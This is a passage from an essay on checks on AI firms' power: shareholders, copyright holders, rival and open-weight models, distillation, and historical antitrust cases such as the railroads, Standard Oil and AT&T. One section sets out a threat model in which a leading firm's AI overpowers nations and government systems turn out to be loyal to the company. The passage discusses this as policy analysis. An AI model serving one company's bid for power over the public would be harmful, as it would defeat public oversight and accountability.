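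Anthropic's listing opened the company to ordinary shareholders, who have less leverage. Before a listing, a large investor can leave a firm short of cash by refusing to invest. A shareholder who sells on the stock market is paid by another investor, and the firm keeps the money it has already raised. Sales hurt the firm only if they push down the share price, which reduces what it can raise by selling new shares and what its employees' shares are worth. Selling in protest also transfers the shares to a buyer with fewer objections.

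Shareholders can vote as well, but AI firms have limited what those votes can do. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold shares with extra votes that give them just over half of the total, so no shareholder proposal can pass if both oppose it. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders have less control because the Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over board seats. This may help the public if shareholders want faster growth and the trust wants more caution.

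A stock market listing forces a company to publish audited accounts and disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue if those statements are misleading. Large index funds might also have reason to favor restraint, because they own shares in thousands of companies and would lose money if an AI firm caused wide economic disruption. But the same funds own shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, and much of the funds' recent gains came from the AI boom.

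### Authors and publishers as suppliers

Writers, artists and news organizations supply much of the material that AI firms use for training, often without agreeing to it. They can refuse permission, but this gives them leverage only if courts rule that the firms need permission.

In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic had not broken copyright law by training its models on books, because training was a fair use, which the law allows without permission or payment. He also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But he ruled that it had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies, and he allowed authors to sue over these as a class.

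A class action gets around the free-rider problem because it includes every eligible person who does not opt out. It also increased the possible damages. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, and nearly 500,000 books qualified, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors' leverage came almost entirely from copyright law and the court's decision to let them sue together.

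The settlement covered past piracy and gave authors little power over future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a firm can buy one copy of a book and scan it. This is the firm's fallback in the bargaining formula. A used paperback may cost $10, so an author who wants $3,000 for a license has to offer something the paperback does not.

Other judges have been less favorable to AI firms. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence. But he thought training without permission would often be illegal, since AI could flood the market with competing books. In November 2025 London's High Court ruled that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had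 memorized song lyrics. As long as courts disagree, the threat of a lawsuit gives copyright owners some leverage, especially if they can afford to sue.

Large publishers have sold licenses to AI firms. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 and licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. An AI firm can replace any one newspaper, but it needs somebody's reporting to answer questions about today's news. A novelist whose books are already in the training data has much less to offer. Publishers that sign also become the AI firm's business partners, so they have less reason to join others in refusing to license their work.

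*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that these suppliers bargain together. It argues that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price toward zero, however much it cost to produce. Producers have still earned something, helped by copyright and by the difficulty of extracting useful facts from a large body of text. AI makes that extraction much easier, including for facts and ideas that copyright does not protect. If producers cannot earn a return, they will produce less, and the companies best able to exploit information will capture most of its value.

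Their remedy is a data intermediary, of the kind Prewitt proposed elsewhere, formed by journalists, researchers or artists. Besides payment, it could ask for regular reports and limits on how a firm uses a model. Vincent and colleagues call on antitrust agencies to confirm that such groups are legal, as Congress did for farmers in 1922. They also want better methods for estimating how much a dataset contributes to a model, since neither side can easily tell what a license is worth.

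Alexander opposes giving news organizations and other intermediaries this kind of exemption because she expects it mainly to enrich them. Her objection is strongest if the bargaining is only about money. An AI firm could pay the publishers and raise its prices, leaving the public no better off, as with the shoppers in the cereal example. Her objection is weaker if the payments support reporters and researchers who would otherwise stop working, or if the group wins limits on how the firm uses its models.

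Permission to bargain together may also achieve little if the other side can do without the product. A Canadian law of 2023 let news organizations negotiate jointly with Google and Meta over links to their articles. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. AI firms might find it harder to give up human writing altogether, but a firm that rejected the terms of a writers' coalition could train on the output of a model whose maker had accepted them. Developers already train models on the output of other companies' models.

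## Whether rival firms and open-weight models are enough

Customers who can easily switch to another AI model have less need to organize, because competition already restrains the firm. Competition also shrinks the monopoly profit that, in Galbraith's theory, rewards people for organizing. Researchers disagree about whether the leading AI firms will keep facing serious rivals, but some of these firms' power does not depend on whether they do.

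### Why the industry might concentrate

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see a tendency toward natural monopoly in AI. A developer has to train a model before it can sell anything, and the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. Once the model is trained, answering each question costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each customer costs $5 to serve. A firm with 10 million customers needs $105 from each to break even, while a firm with 100 million needs only $15. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday and edit an essay, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

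Spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year, so a market of a given size could support fewer developers over time. AI might therefore repeat the history of online platforms, where many companies lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits. But the market for AI was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

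They also worried about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google, for example, designs chips, trains models and builds those models into Gmail and Google Docs. Such a company could deny rivals computing power or customers. It could also charge less, because it adds only one profit margin, while separate companies would each add their own.

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless described the competition of late 2024 as fierce. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them was Elon Musk's xAI, which had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

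### Three features that favor competition

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib base their argument on three features of the industry, one of which is that followers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib point out that the GPT-4 figure does too.

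Followers save money partly because better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. Goldstein and Salib compare this with a railroad industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so the first company would not have kept its monopoly for long. Followers also save because a model's performance improves slowly as its developer adds computing. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing cuts a model's errors by a fifth. If the leader's model gets 8 percent of answers wrong, a rival with a tenth of the computing gets 10 percent wrong, which is good enough for many customers.

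The second feature is that user data matters less than it used to. Developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This requires well-designed problems more than millions of users, so the most popular model is less able to keep pulling ahead by learning from its users' data. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical jobs, such as an electrician's, by directing people on site.

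The third is that some market power encourages innovation. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that companies innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from a breakthrough. A firm that earns high profits for six months before cheaper models catch up has a strong reason to build its next model. This is an argument against breaking up the leading firms or regulating their prices, but it doesn't help show that the market will stay competitive.

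The argument depends mostly on the first feature, and costs have changed since Goldstein and Salib wrote. They compared GPT-5's training cost, perhaps $1 billion, with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025. But a frontier firm also pays for experiments and for the computers that serve its customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A follower can skip some of the experiments, but it still needs data centers to serve as many people.

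### Four possible markets

Which side is right depends largely on how much it costs to build a competitive model and whether customers can use one model in place of another. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) combines these two factors into four scenarios.

| Scenario | Cost of building a competitive model | Are models interchangeable? | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Low | Yes | Companies that build and distribute applications |
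| Brent Crude AI | High | Yes | Owners of computing infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Low | Only for general tasks | Companies with specialized data and a place in an industry |
| Big AI | High | No | A few frontier firms and large technology companies |

Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four. Only Big AI would justify investors' valuations of the frontier firms, so those investors are betting that Goldstein and Salib are wrong.

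The evidence on cost favors the two expensive scenarios. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center needs about $38 billion up front. The evidence on whether models are interchangeable is mixed. Apple could choose among three firms' models for Siri, but Cursor's programmers wanted Claude in particular. Goldstein and Salib note that some people may pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because each is better at different things. Such differences help several firms survive, but they also let each firm charge more to customers who prefer its model.

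Whether rival firms and open-weight models are enough probably depends on the task. If last year's models can summarize a meeting well enough, the market for summaries already resembles Generic AI. A company trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do may need the best model available, and only a few firms can sell it one.

### How far behind the followers are

The leading firms' models are similarly capable. In November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are somewhat behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The lag was about three months in October 2025.

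Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

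Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. However, Moonshot chose those tests. Chinese developers are also short of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, in Tennessee.

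An open-weight model gives a customer a more dependable fallback than another closed model does, because nobody can withdraw a model that the customer runs on its own computers. Anthropic could cut off Windsurf's direct access to Claude within days. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from criminals either. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

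Customers also depend on developers continuing to publish their models. Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024, but Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing its parameters. Baidu, a Chinese search company, did the opposite and opened a model after DeepSeek's success. Both decisions followed the companies' commercial interests, which could change again.

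### What falling costs show

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. He tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

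Estimates of how fast AI prices fall depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found annual declines of about 25-fold on one mathematics test and threefold on another. These figures also track the price of a fixed level of performance, so a customer who always buys the newest model and gives it longer tasks may still spend more each year.

Falling costs help customers but are weak evidence that outsiders are restraining the leading firms. Both models in Roodman and Bye's example came from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten frontier firms less than people think, because those firms' own models are getting cheaper at every level of performance. An open-weight developer therefore has to beat the leader's small model on price and its large model on quality.

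### The dispute over distillation

Followers can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Google has complained too, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning methods.

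The leading firms object that distillation lets rivals take the results of expensive research, and their terms of use generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competitor. Authors whose books the same firms used without permission could make a similar complaint. Distillation is one reason customers have cheap alternatives.

Distillation has limits, as researchers found when they distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics test and 71.5 percent on science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent. One with 1.5 billion still scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science, where guessing would get about 25 percent.

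Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such methods let a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power keep up. It concludes, on admittedly patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Copying published methods helps less, because the leaders can copy the followers' methods too.

Korinek and Vipra report that developers increased the computing used to train frontier models about 4.1-fold a year. If the computing needed to reach a given quality also halves every eight months, each unit of computing achieves 2.8 times as much after a year, and the frontier advances as if computing grew 11.6-fold a year. By this rough calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would be about 11 months behind. If distillation reduced the disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the lag would be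 about five months, which is close to what Epoch AI measured.

On these figures, a leader that stopped distillation might double its lead, but rivals would still follow. It could protect its lead more by keeping its best model for its own use or for selected customers. Rivals then couldn't distill the model, and other customers couldn't buy it. The competition that Goldstein and Salib describe therefore depends partly on the leading firms continuing to sell their best models.

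### When a lead of a few months could be decisive

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that today's close race could end suddenly. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, but that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will amount to far more progress. Korinek and Vipra described a similar "intelligence feedback loop" in 2024, in which the firm with the best internal model builds the next one fastest.

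Epoch AI's figure of 8 points for four months implies that the frontier was moving at about 2 points a month, so a firm three months ahead would lead by 6 points. If its models then became good enough to make its research ten times as fast, it would gain another 60 points in the three months before its rival reached the same level. That is almost twice the gap between the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

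Cotra argues that with such a lead, the company's own AI might be the only thing able to defend people against the company. The police and the army would have to rely on systems that could be loyal to the company or its chief executive. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

The argument depends on the tenfold figure, which is invented. Faster coding alone would speed up research much less. The slow return on extra computing, which helps followers, also makes it harder for a leader to extend its lead. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years.

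Cotra does not think keeping several firms evenly matched is a good solution. It would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each firm less time to make its systems safe. She prefers two other measures. The first would require a company to sell any model it uses internally. Rivals, auditors and governments could then defend themselves with the same tools, and firms that are behind could learn from them. But criminals could buy them too, and a firm might comply in name only, by charging a price almost nobody could pay. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop executives from secretly changing that training. Both measures would need an outside body to check compliance.

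In a comment on Cotra's essay, Linch objected that governments would probably take control first, by partly or fully nationalizing AI companies. The president's officials might then decide which models a company releases and what its systems are trained to value. Governments have the means to do this, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will put heavy pressure on a firm over a much smaller matter. But they would have to recognize the danger in time, which is difficult if the most capable model never leaves the company. Linch also found nationalization worrying, since it would concentrate the same power in a government.

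### Power that rivals share

Even permanent competition would leave AI firms with political influence. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent as profit. Customers get excellent terms, but the companies are still "immensely powerful". Each would earn $100 billion a year in profit, and governments and other businesses would rely on what the four companies sell.

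Competition limits a firm when a rival can win its customers by behaving differently, for example by charging less. But if all four firms want lower taxes on AI companies or less liability for the harm their models cause, none of them gains customers by arguing the other side. A business can switch from Claude to ChatGPT, but switching doesn't change a law that Anthropic and OpenAI both lobbied for. As Olson's theory predicts, a handful of firms can also agree on a joint campaign far more easily than the public can organize against it.

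Thin profits make it harder for any one firm to restrain itself. At a margin of 1 percent, a safety measure that costs 1 percent of revenue takes all of a firm's profit if its rivals don't adopt it. If a law imposes the same cost on every firm, they can all raise their prices a little. This helps explain why Anthropic was unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry did.

Rivals oppose one another in politics when their interests differ. A company that publishes open-weight models has good reason to fight a licensing rule that its closed competitors could easily meet. But the company wants room for its own business, which may not be what the public needs. For example, the British merchants who broke the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India left the Company's rule there in place.

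## How antitrust and regulation arose, and when they failed

In the late nineteenth century, the United States developed two kinds of law that could bind rival firms at once. Regulation gives an agency power over an industry's prices or conduct, while antitrust law forbids firms to dominate a market by combining or by shutting out competitors. Because the state creates both checks, they support Galbraith's theory only if the people under a monopoly's power organized to get them.

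### Farmers against the railroads

By the 1860s several railroads competed to carry grain between the big Midwestern cities and the East Coast, and boats offered another route when the waterways were open. Most farm towns had one railroad and no water route, and the railroad charged them high prices for the short trip to the nearest hub.

*The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) describes how farmers lost their earlier protections against the railroads. States put price ceilings in railroad charters in the 1850s, but the railroads' costs then fell so far that the ceilings no longer held prices down. Farmers could also sue over unfair rates, usually in their own county courthouse, but from 1863 Congress and the Supreme Court moved almost all such suits to federal courts, which were farther away and less sympathetic.

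Farmers already had an organization they could use, the Patrons of Husbandry, or Grange. It began as a social and educational society, so farmers had a reason to join whether or not it won lower rates. This is one of Olson's solutions to the free-rider problem. In 1873 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed "Granger laws" that capped rates and limited price discrimination.

Farmers had organized well enough to pass these laws but not to defend them for long. The railroads argued that the laws confiscated their investment and would stop them from building new lines. Minnesota gave up setting rates after a year, and Wisconsin repealed its law in 1876. The Grange was also shrinking quickly. In Iowa, the number of local branches for every 100,000 farm people fell from 806 in September 1874 to 382 in July 1876.

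Illinois kept its law, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld it. In *Munn v. Illinois*, a case about grain warehouses, the Court let states regulate property "clothed with a public interest", and it approved the railroad laws at the same time. But in October 1886, in the *Wabash* case, it ruled that a state could not regulate the price of any part of a shipment that crossed state lines, as much of the farmers' grain did.

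### A commission that could not set rates

After *Wabash*, only Congress could regulate interstate railroad rates. Members had introduced more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The ruling ended a stalemate between the House, where farmers and other local shippers were strong, and the Senate, where the railroads were. The Interstate Commerce Act, which became law in February 1887, required "reasonable and just" rates, forbade railroads to charge more for a shorter trip than a longer one over the same line, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce these rules.

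The act let the ICC reject an unreasonable rate but did not expressly let it set a new one. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates. A railroad that lost a case over a $10 rate could therefore charge $9.90 and wait for the next complaint. A second ruling that year weakened the ban on charging more for shorter trips than for longer ones. Justice John Marshall Harlan protested that the rulings stripped the commission "of authority to do anything of an effective character", according to *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, an encyclopedia entry on the two cases. The railroads won 15 of 16 Supreme Court cases over the ICC's rate rulings, according to the University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*.

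Congress restored the ICC's power in stages. The Elkins Act of 1903 banned rebates, the secret discounts that large shippers extracted from railroads. The Hepburn Act, which President Theodore Roosevelt had asked for, became law on June 29, 1906. It let the commission set a maximum rate after ruling against the existing one in a hearing (Gordon, *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)*).

### Standard Oil and the Sherman Act

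John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil was one of the shippers that had profited from rebates. In 1872 Rockefeller and a few other refiners secretly agreed with the railroads that everyone's freight rates would rise but the group would receive rebates, even on oil its competitors shipped. Oil producers in western Pennsylvania found out and refused to sell to the group, and the railroads abandoned the plan within weeks. This self-generated check worked, but Rockefeller had meanwhile bought most of his competitors in Cleveland, and the producers' later attempts to hold back oil failed because too many of them kept drilling.

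By about 1880 Standard Oil refined some 90 percent of the country's oil. In 1882 the shareholders of about 40 companies handed their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one. Other industries copied this arrangement, and "trust" became the popular word for a monopoly. Congress responded by passing the Sherman Act of 1890, with only one member voting against it. The act banned combinations "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolize.

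The act failed its first major test. The American Sugar Refining Company had bought its main competitors and controlled 98 percent of the country's refining capacity. In 1895 the Supreme Court ruled that manufacturing was not commerce, so the federal government could not stop the purchases. Later rulings held that railroad cartels were illegal. Competitors apparently could not legally agree on prices, but they could merge into one company and set whatever price they liked. Between 1898 and 1902, more than 2,600 firms disappeared through mergers.

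In 1892 a state court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust, but Standard Oil survived by reorganizing under New Jersey's more permissive law. Roosevelt's government sued it in 1906, after Ida Tarbell's reporting had turned much of the public against the company. In 1911 the Supreme Court split it into 34 companies. By then, new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had helped rivals reduce its share of refining to about two-thirds.

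| Check | Organized complaint | Law | Effect | Complaint to law | Law to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois railroad law | 1862 | 1873 | 1877 | 11 years | 4 years |
| Federal railroad regulation | Late 1860s | 1887 | 1906 | Nearly 20 years | 19 years |
| Breakup of Standard Oil | 1872 | 1890 | 1911 | 18 years | 21 years |

These dates involve some judgment. Railroads were a main topic at an Illinois constitutional convention in 1862, but farmers had complained before then. The delay for federal railroad regulation may also have been shorter than it looks, because rates for short trips fell soon after 1887. Even so, people with a strong grievance waited a long time for a law, and about half the work remained after it passed.

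### What changed when McKinley died

Enforcement of the Sherman Act changed abruptly 11 years after it became law. President William McKinley had won the 1896 election with at least $3.5 million in campaign money, against about $400,000 for the Democrats. His two largest donors were the banker J. P. Morgan and Standard Oil. His government brought only three antitrust cases, none against a manufacturer. His vice president, Theodore Roosevelt, had criticized the trusts as governor of New York. Insurance companies had helped put Roosevelt on the ticket because they wanted him out of New York after he removed a corrupt insurance regulator.

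An anarchist shot President McKinley on September 6, 1901. Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2020), in *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, used the stock market's reaction to estimate what investors expected from a change of president when the law, Congress and the courts stayed the same. They compared 24 companies that had recently taken part in mergers, and so were most at risk of antitrust suits, with 24 that had not.

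| Trading day | News | Average change in share prices | Extra change for recently merged firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | McKinley shot | −6.2% | −1.75 points |
| September 9 | Doctors expect him to recover | +3.3% | +1.97 points |
| September 13 | McKinley close to death | −5.1% | −1.41 points |
| September 16 | Roosevelt promises to continue his policies | +4.9% | +1.97 points |

The fall on September 13 is the most informative because investors had known about the shooting for a week, so fear of anarchists cannot easily explain it. They were reacting to the prospect of Roosevelt becoming president. The extra changes in the last column allow for general market movements, company size and whether the company was a railroad.

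Roosevelt might have worried investors for other reasons, such as his views on tariffs or unions, but the results held up when Baker and colleagues allowed for companies' exports and their ties to McKinley's donors. A later event also supports the antitrust explanation. In February 1902 Roosevelt's attorney general unexpectedly announced a suit against Northern Securities, a company Morgan had created to combine competing railroads. Recently merged firms then lost about 1.3 percent of their value relative to other firms, and over the next few years their return on shareholders' money fell about 1.5 percentage points more, with no clear drop in investment. The sample is small, though, and company accounts from the period are patchy.

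The public was as angry about the trusts in August 1901 as it was in October, so popular pressure alone can't explain the change. Some historians think McKinley would have acted against the trusts in his second term, but investors evidently expected him to do less than Roosevelt.

### Who wanted regulation

The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* attributes the act largely to "decades of public demand". The best evidence for this comes from Illinois, where in 1870 people voted separately on the part of a new state constitution that authorized railroad regulation. Kanazawa and Noll compared the votes by county and found that rural areas overwhelmingly favored regulation, whether they had one railroad or several. Support was weaker in counties with no railroad, where some voters probably feared that regulation would keep one from coming. That fear seems to have been mistaken,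 since the researchers found no sign that regulation slowed construction.

Other accounts give businesses a larger role. Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, argues that much of the agitation for state regulation came from merchants who thought their towns paid too much compared with others. It also notes that 28 of 53 railroad presidents in the 1870s held political jobs before or during their presidency, so the railroads had ties to government too. Merchants fit Galbraith's theory as well as farmers do, because they were also customers of a monopoly.

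The historian Gabriel Kolko gave an account more damaging to Galbraith. According to Harbeson (1967), most historians had believed that the railroads bitterly resisted regulation. Kolko (2015), in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916*, first published in 1965, argued that the railroads encouraged federal regulation to solve their own problems. Railroads that served the same cities kept agreeing on prices and then undercutting one another, and a federal agency could hold the prices steady for them.

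Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, found that farmers and railroads could both gain from the Act. Its ban on charging more for shorter trips pushed railroads to lower local rates and raise long-distance ones. For example, a railroad might carry 100 tons on a short trip at $10 a ton and 200 tons on a long trip, where it has competitors, at $6. If it then charges $8 for both and carries 110 tons on the short trip and 180 on the long one, its revenue rises from $2,200 to $2,320, although it hauls less freight. A railroad that raised its long-distance price alone would have lost the traffic to competitors, but the law gave them a reason to raise their prices too.

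Share prices fit this explanation. Gilligan and colleagues measured how they moved around the *Wabash* ruling and again in spring 1887, when the ICC began work. Over the two periods combined, coal companies, which relied on short trips, gained about 16 percent more than general market conditions would predict. Five groups of railroads gained between 2 and 13 percent. The railroads whose price agreements kept collapsing did not gain the most, which counts against Kolko's explanation. The gains were larger where high profits suggested local monopolies. But *Wabash* also freed railroads from state price limits, which may explain some of the increase.

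The losers were mainly big-city shippers, who had enjoyed competitive rates. The 1887 act was therefore partly a victory for customers who had organized against monopolies, but some of their gains came at other customers' expense.

### How the laws failed

The Sherman Act was aimed at concentrated power, but it banned combinations without distinguishing mergers of large companies from unions of their workers. For more than twenty years, it helped employers suppress unions, one of the main checks on that power. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a hatters' union had broken the law by organizing a boycott of a Connecticut manufacturer that refused to recognize it. The company had sued about 200 individual members, and courts tied up their homes and savings until the case ended in 1917 with a payment of about $234,000. Congress tried to exempt unions in 1914, but in 1921 the Court interpreted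 the exemption so narrowly that unions had to wait for protection until the labor laws of the 1930s.

Enforcement against companies weakened after the First World War. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up US Steel, partly because competitors and customers had testified in its favor. Competitors had little reason to object because US Steel kept its prices high enough for them to prosper. In 1925 President Calvin Coolidge appointed William Humphrey, a critic of the Federal Trade Commission, to help run it, and the agency began settling more cases privately. The short-lived National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 went further by letting industries write their own codes of competition, exempt from antitrust law.

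An agency can also stay active while serving the industry it regulates. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. People call this the capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler built on Olson's point that a few producers organize more easily than many customers.

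Stigler thought that an established industry would usually rather have the government keep out newcomers than give the industry money, because newcomers would claim a share of the money. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. After the ICC gained power over trucking in 1935, the number of licensed truckers fell, even though the freight they carried grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new licenses arrived each year.

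Railroads had used regulation against truckers even earlier. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so could take freight from the railroad. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were lower where railroads relied on shorter trips, which trucks could most easily take over, and higher where more farmers owned trucks. Farmers could evidently defeat the railroads where they had enough at stake, so this evidence shows organized groups competing for influence rather than one industry always getting its way.

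Stigler's rule is too strong, and another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Congress freed the airlines to set their own fares and routes in 1978 and opened trucking to newcomers in 1980, although many established companies objected. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's broader insight in a less absolute form. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how rules can improve safety and still protect large firms. Established companies can afford to prove that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the complex banking rules of 2010 led many small banks to close or sell. A costly safety rule for AI could also protect the leading firms, even if they had opposed it.

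### The breakup of AT&T

AT&T ran the Bell System, which employed about a million Americans in 1974 and controlled more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance telephone service. It also made 82 percent of the country's telephone equipment. Any competitor in long-distance service or equipment needed a connection to Bell's local lines. Competitors complained throughout the 1960s and 1970s that Bell refused to connect them, and regulators' rules about Bell's conduct failed to solve the problem.

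The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the trial began in 1981. The Defense Department and others in President Reagan's administration pressed for a settlement that would have spared the company a breakup, but William Baxter, who ran the case, refused. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the separation took effect on January 1, 1984. The breakup required no new law, but it came about 20 years after competitors first complained.

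*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) measured the breakup's effect on patenting by comparing patents in the technologies Bell worked on with those in similar technologies where Bell was not active. Patents by American inventors in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent, or about 1,065 a year. The Bell companies' own patents fell by 24 percent, but the number of their most important inventions did not fall. The local companies also began buying equipment from other manufacturers. The share of equipment that they and the rest of the former Bell System bought from Bell's manufacturing arm fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

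Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, since companies may start patenting more of what they invent without inventing more. But research spending in the industry also rose after Bell's breakup, which makes it less likely that only patenting habits changed. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase, of about 15 percent, in oil patents after the breakup of Standard Oil, which had controlled oil transport much as Bell controlled local lines.

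Parts of both monopolies later recombined. Exxon and Mobil, two of Standard Oil's descendants, merged in 1999. By 2006 one of the seven regional Bell companies had bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and had taken AT&T's name.

### Who brought the state in

The Granger laws fit Galbraith's theory best, because customers of local monopolies organized first and then won a law. The Interstate Commerce Act had a more mixed origin, since railroads helped shape it and some gained from it. In the Standard Oil case, independent oil producers and refiners kept up the pressure for decades, but the company's breakup also depended on a president willing to sue. AT&T's main opponents were would-be competitors, and its millions of telephone customers played little part. That case is better evidence that excluded competitors will seek the state's help than that customers will.

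Companies that build products on AI models are the most likely to make a similar complaint against an AI firm. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a rival to its own coding tool, it acted much as Bell had toward competing long-distance companies. But Windsurf could use other models, while Bell's competitors had no other way to reach most telephones. A court would therefore have less reason to intervene unless the number of leading AI firms fell.

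In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler 2026), a former head of the Federal Communications Commission warns that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The financial panic of 1893 bankrupted many railroads, and a wave of mergers came in 1900 and 1901, after the industry had recovered. McKinley's government did not challenge the mergers. Roosevelt's government was able to sue Northern Securities within six months of his taking office because the law it used already existed. Regulating railroad rates took nearly 40 years because Congress had to write a new law and then repair it after the courts had weakened it.

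## What governments have done about frontier AI firms

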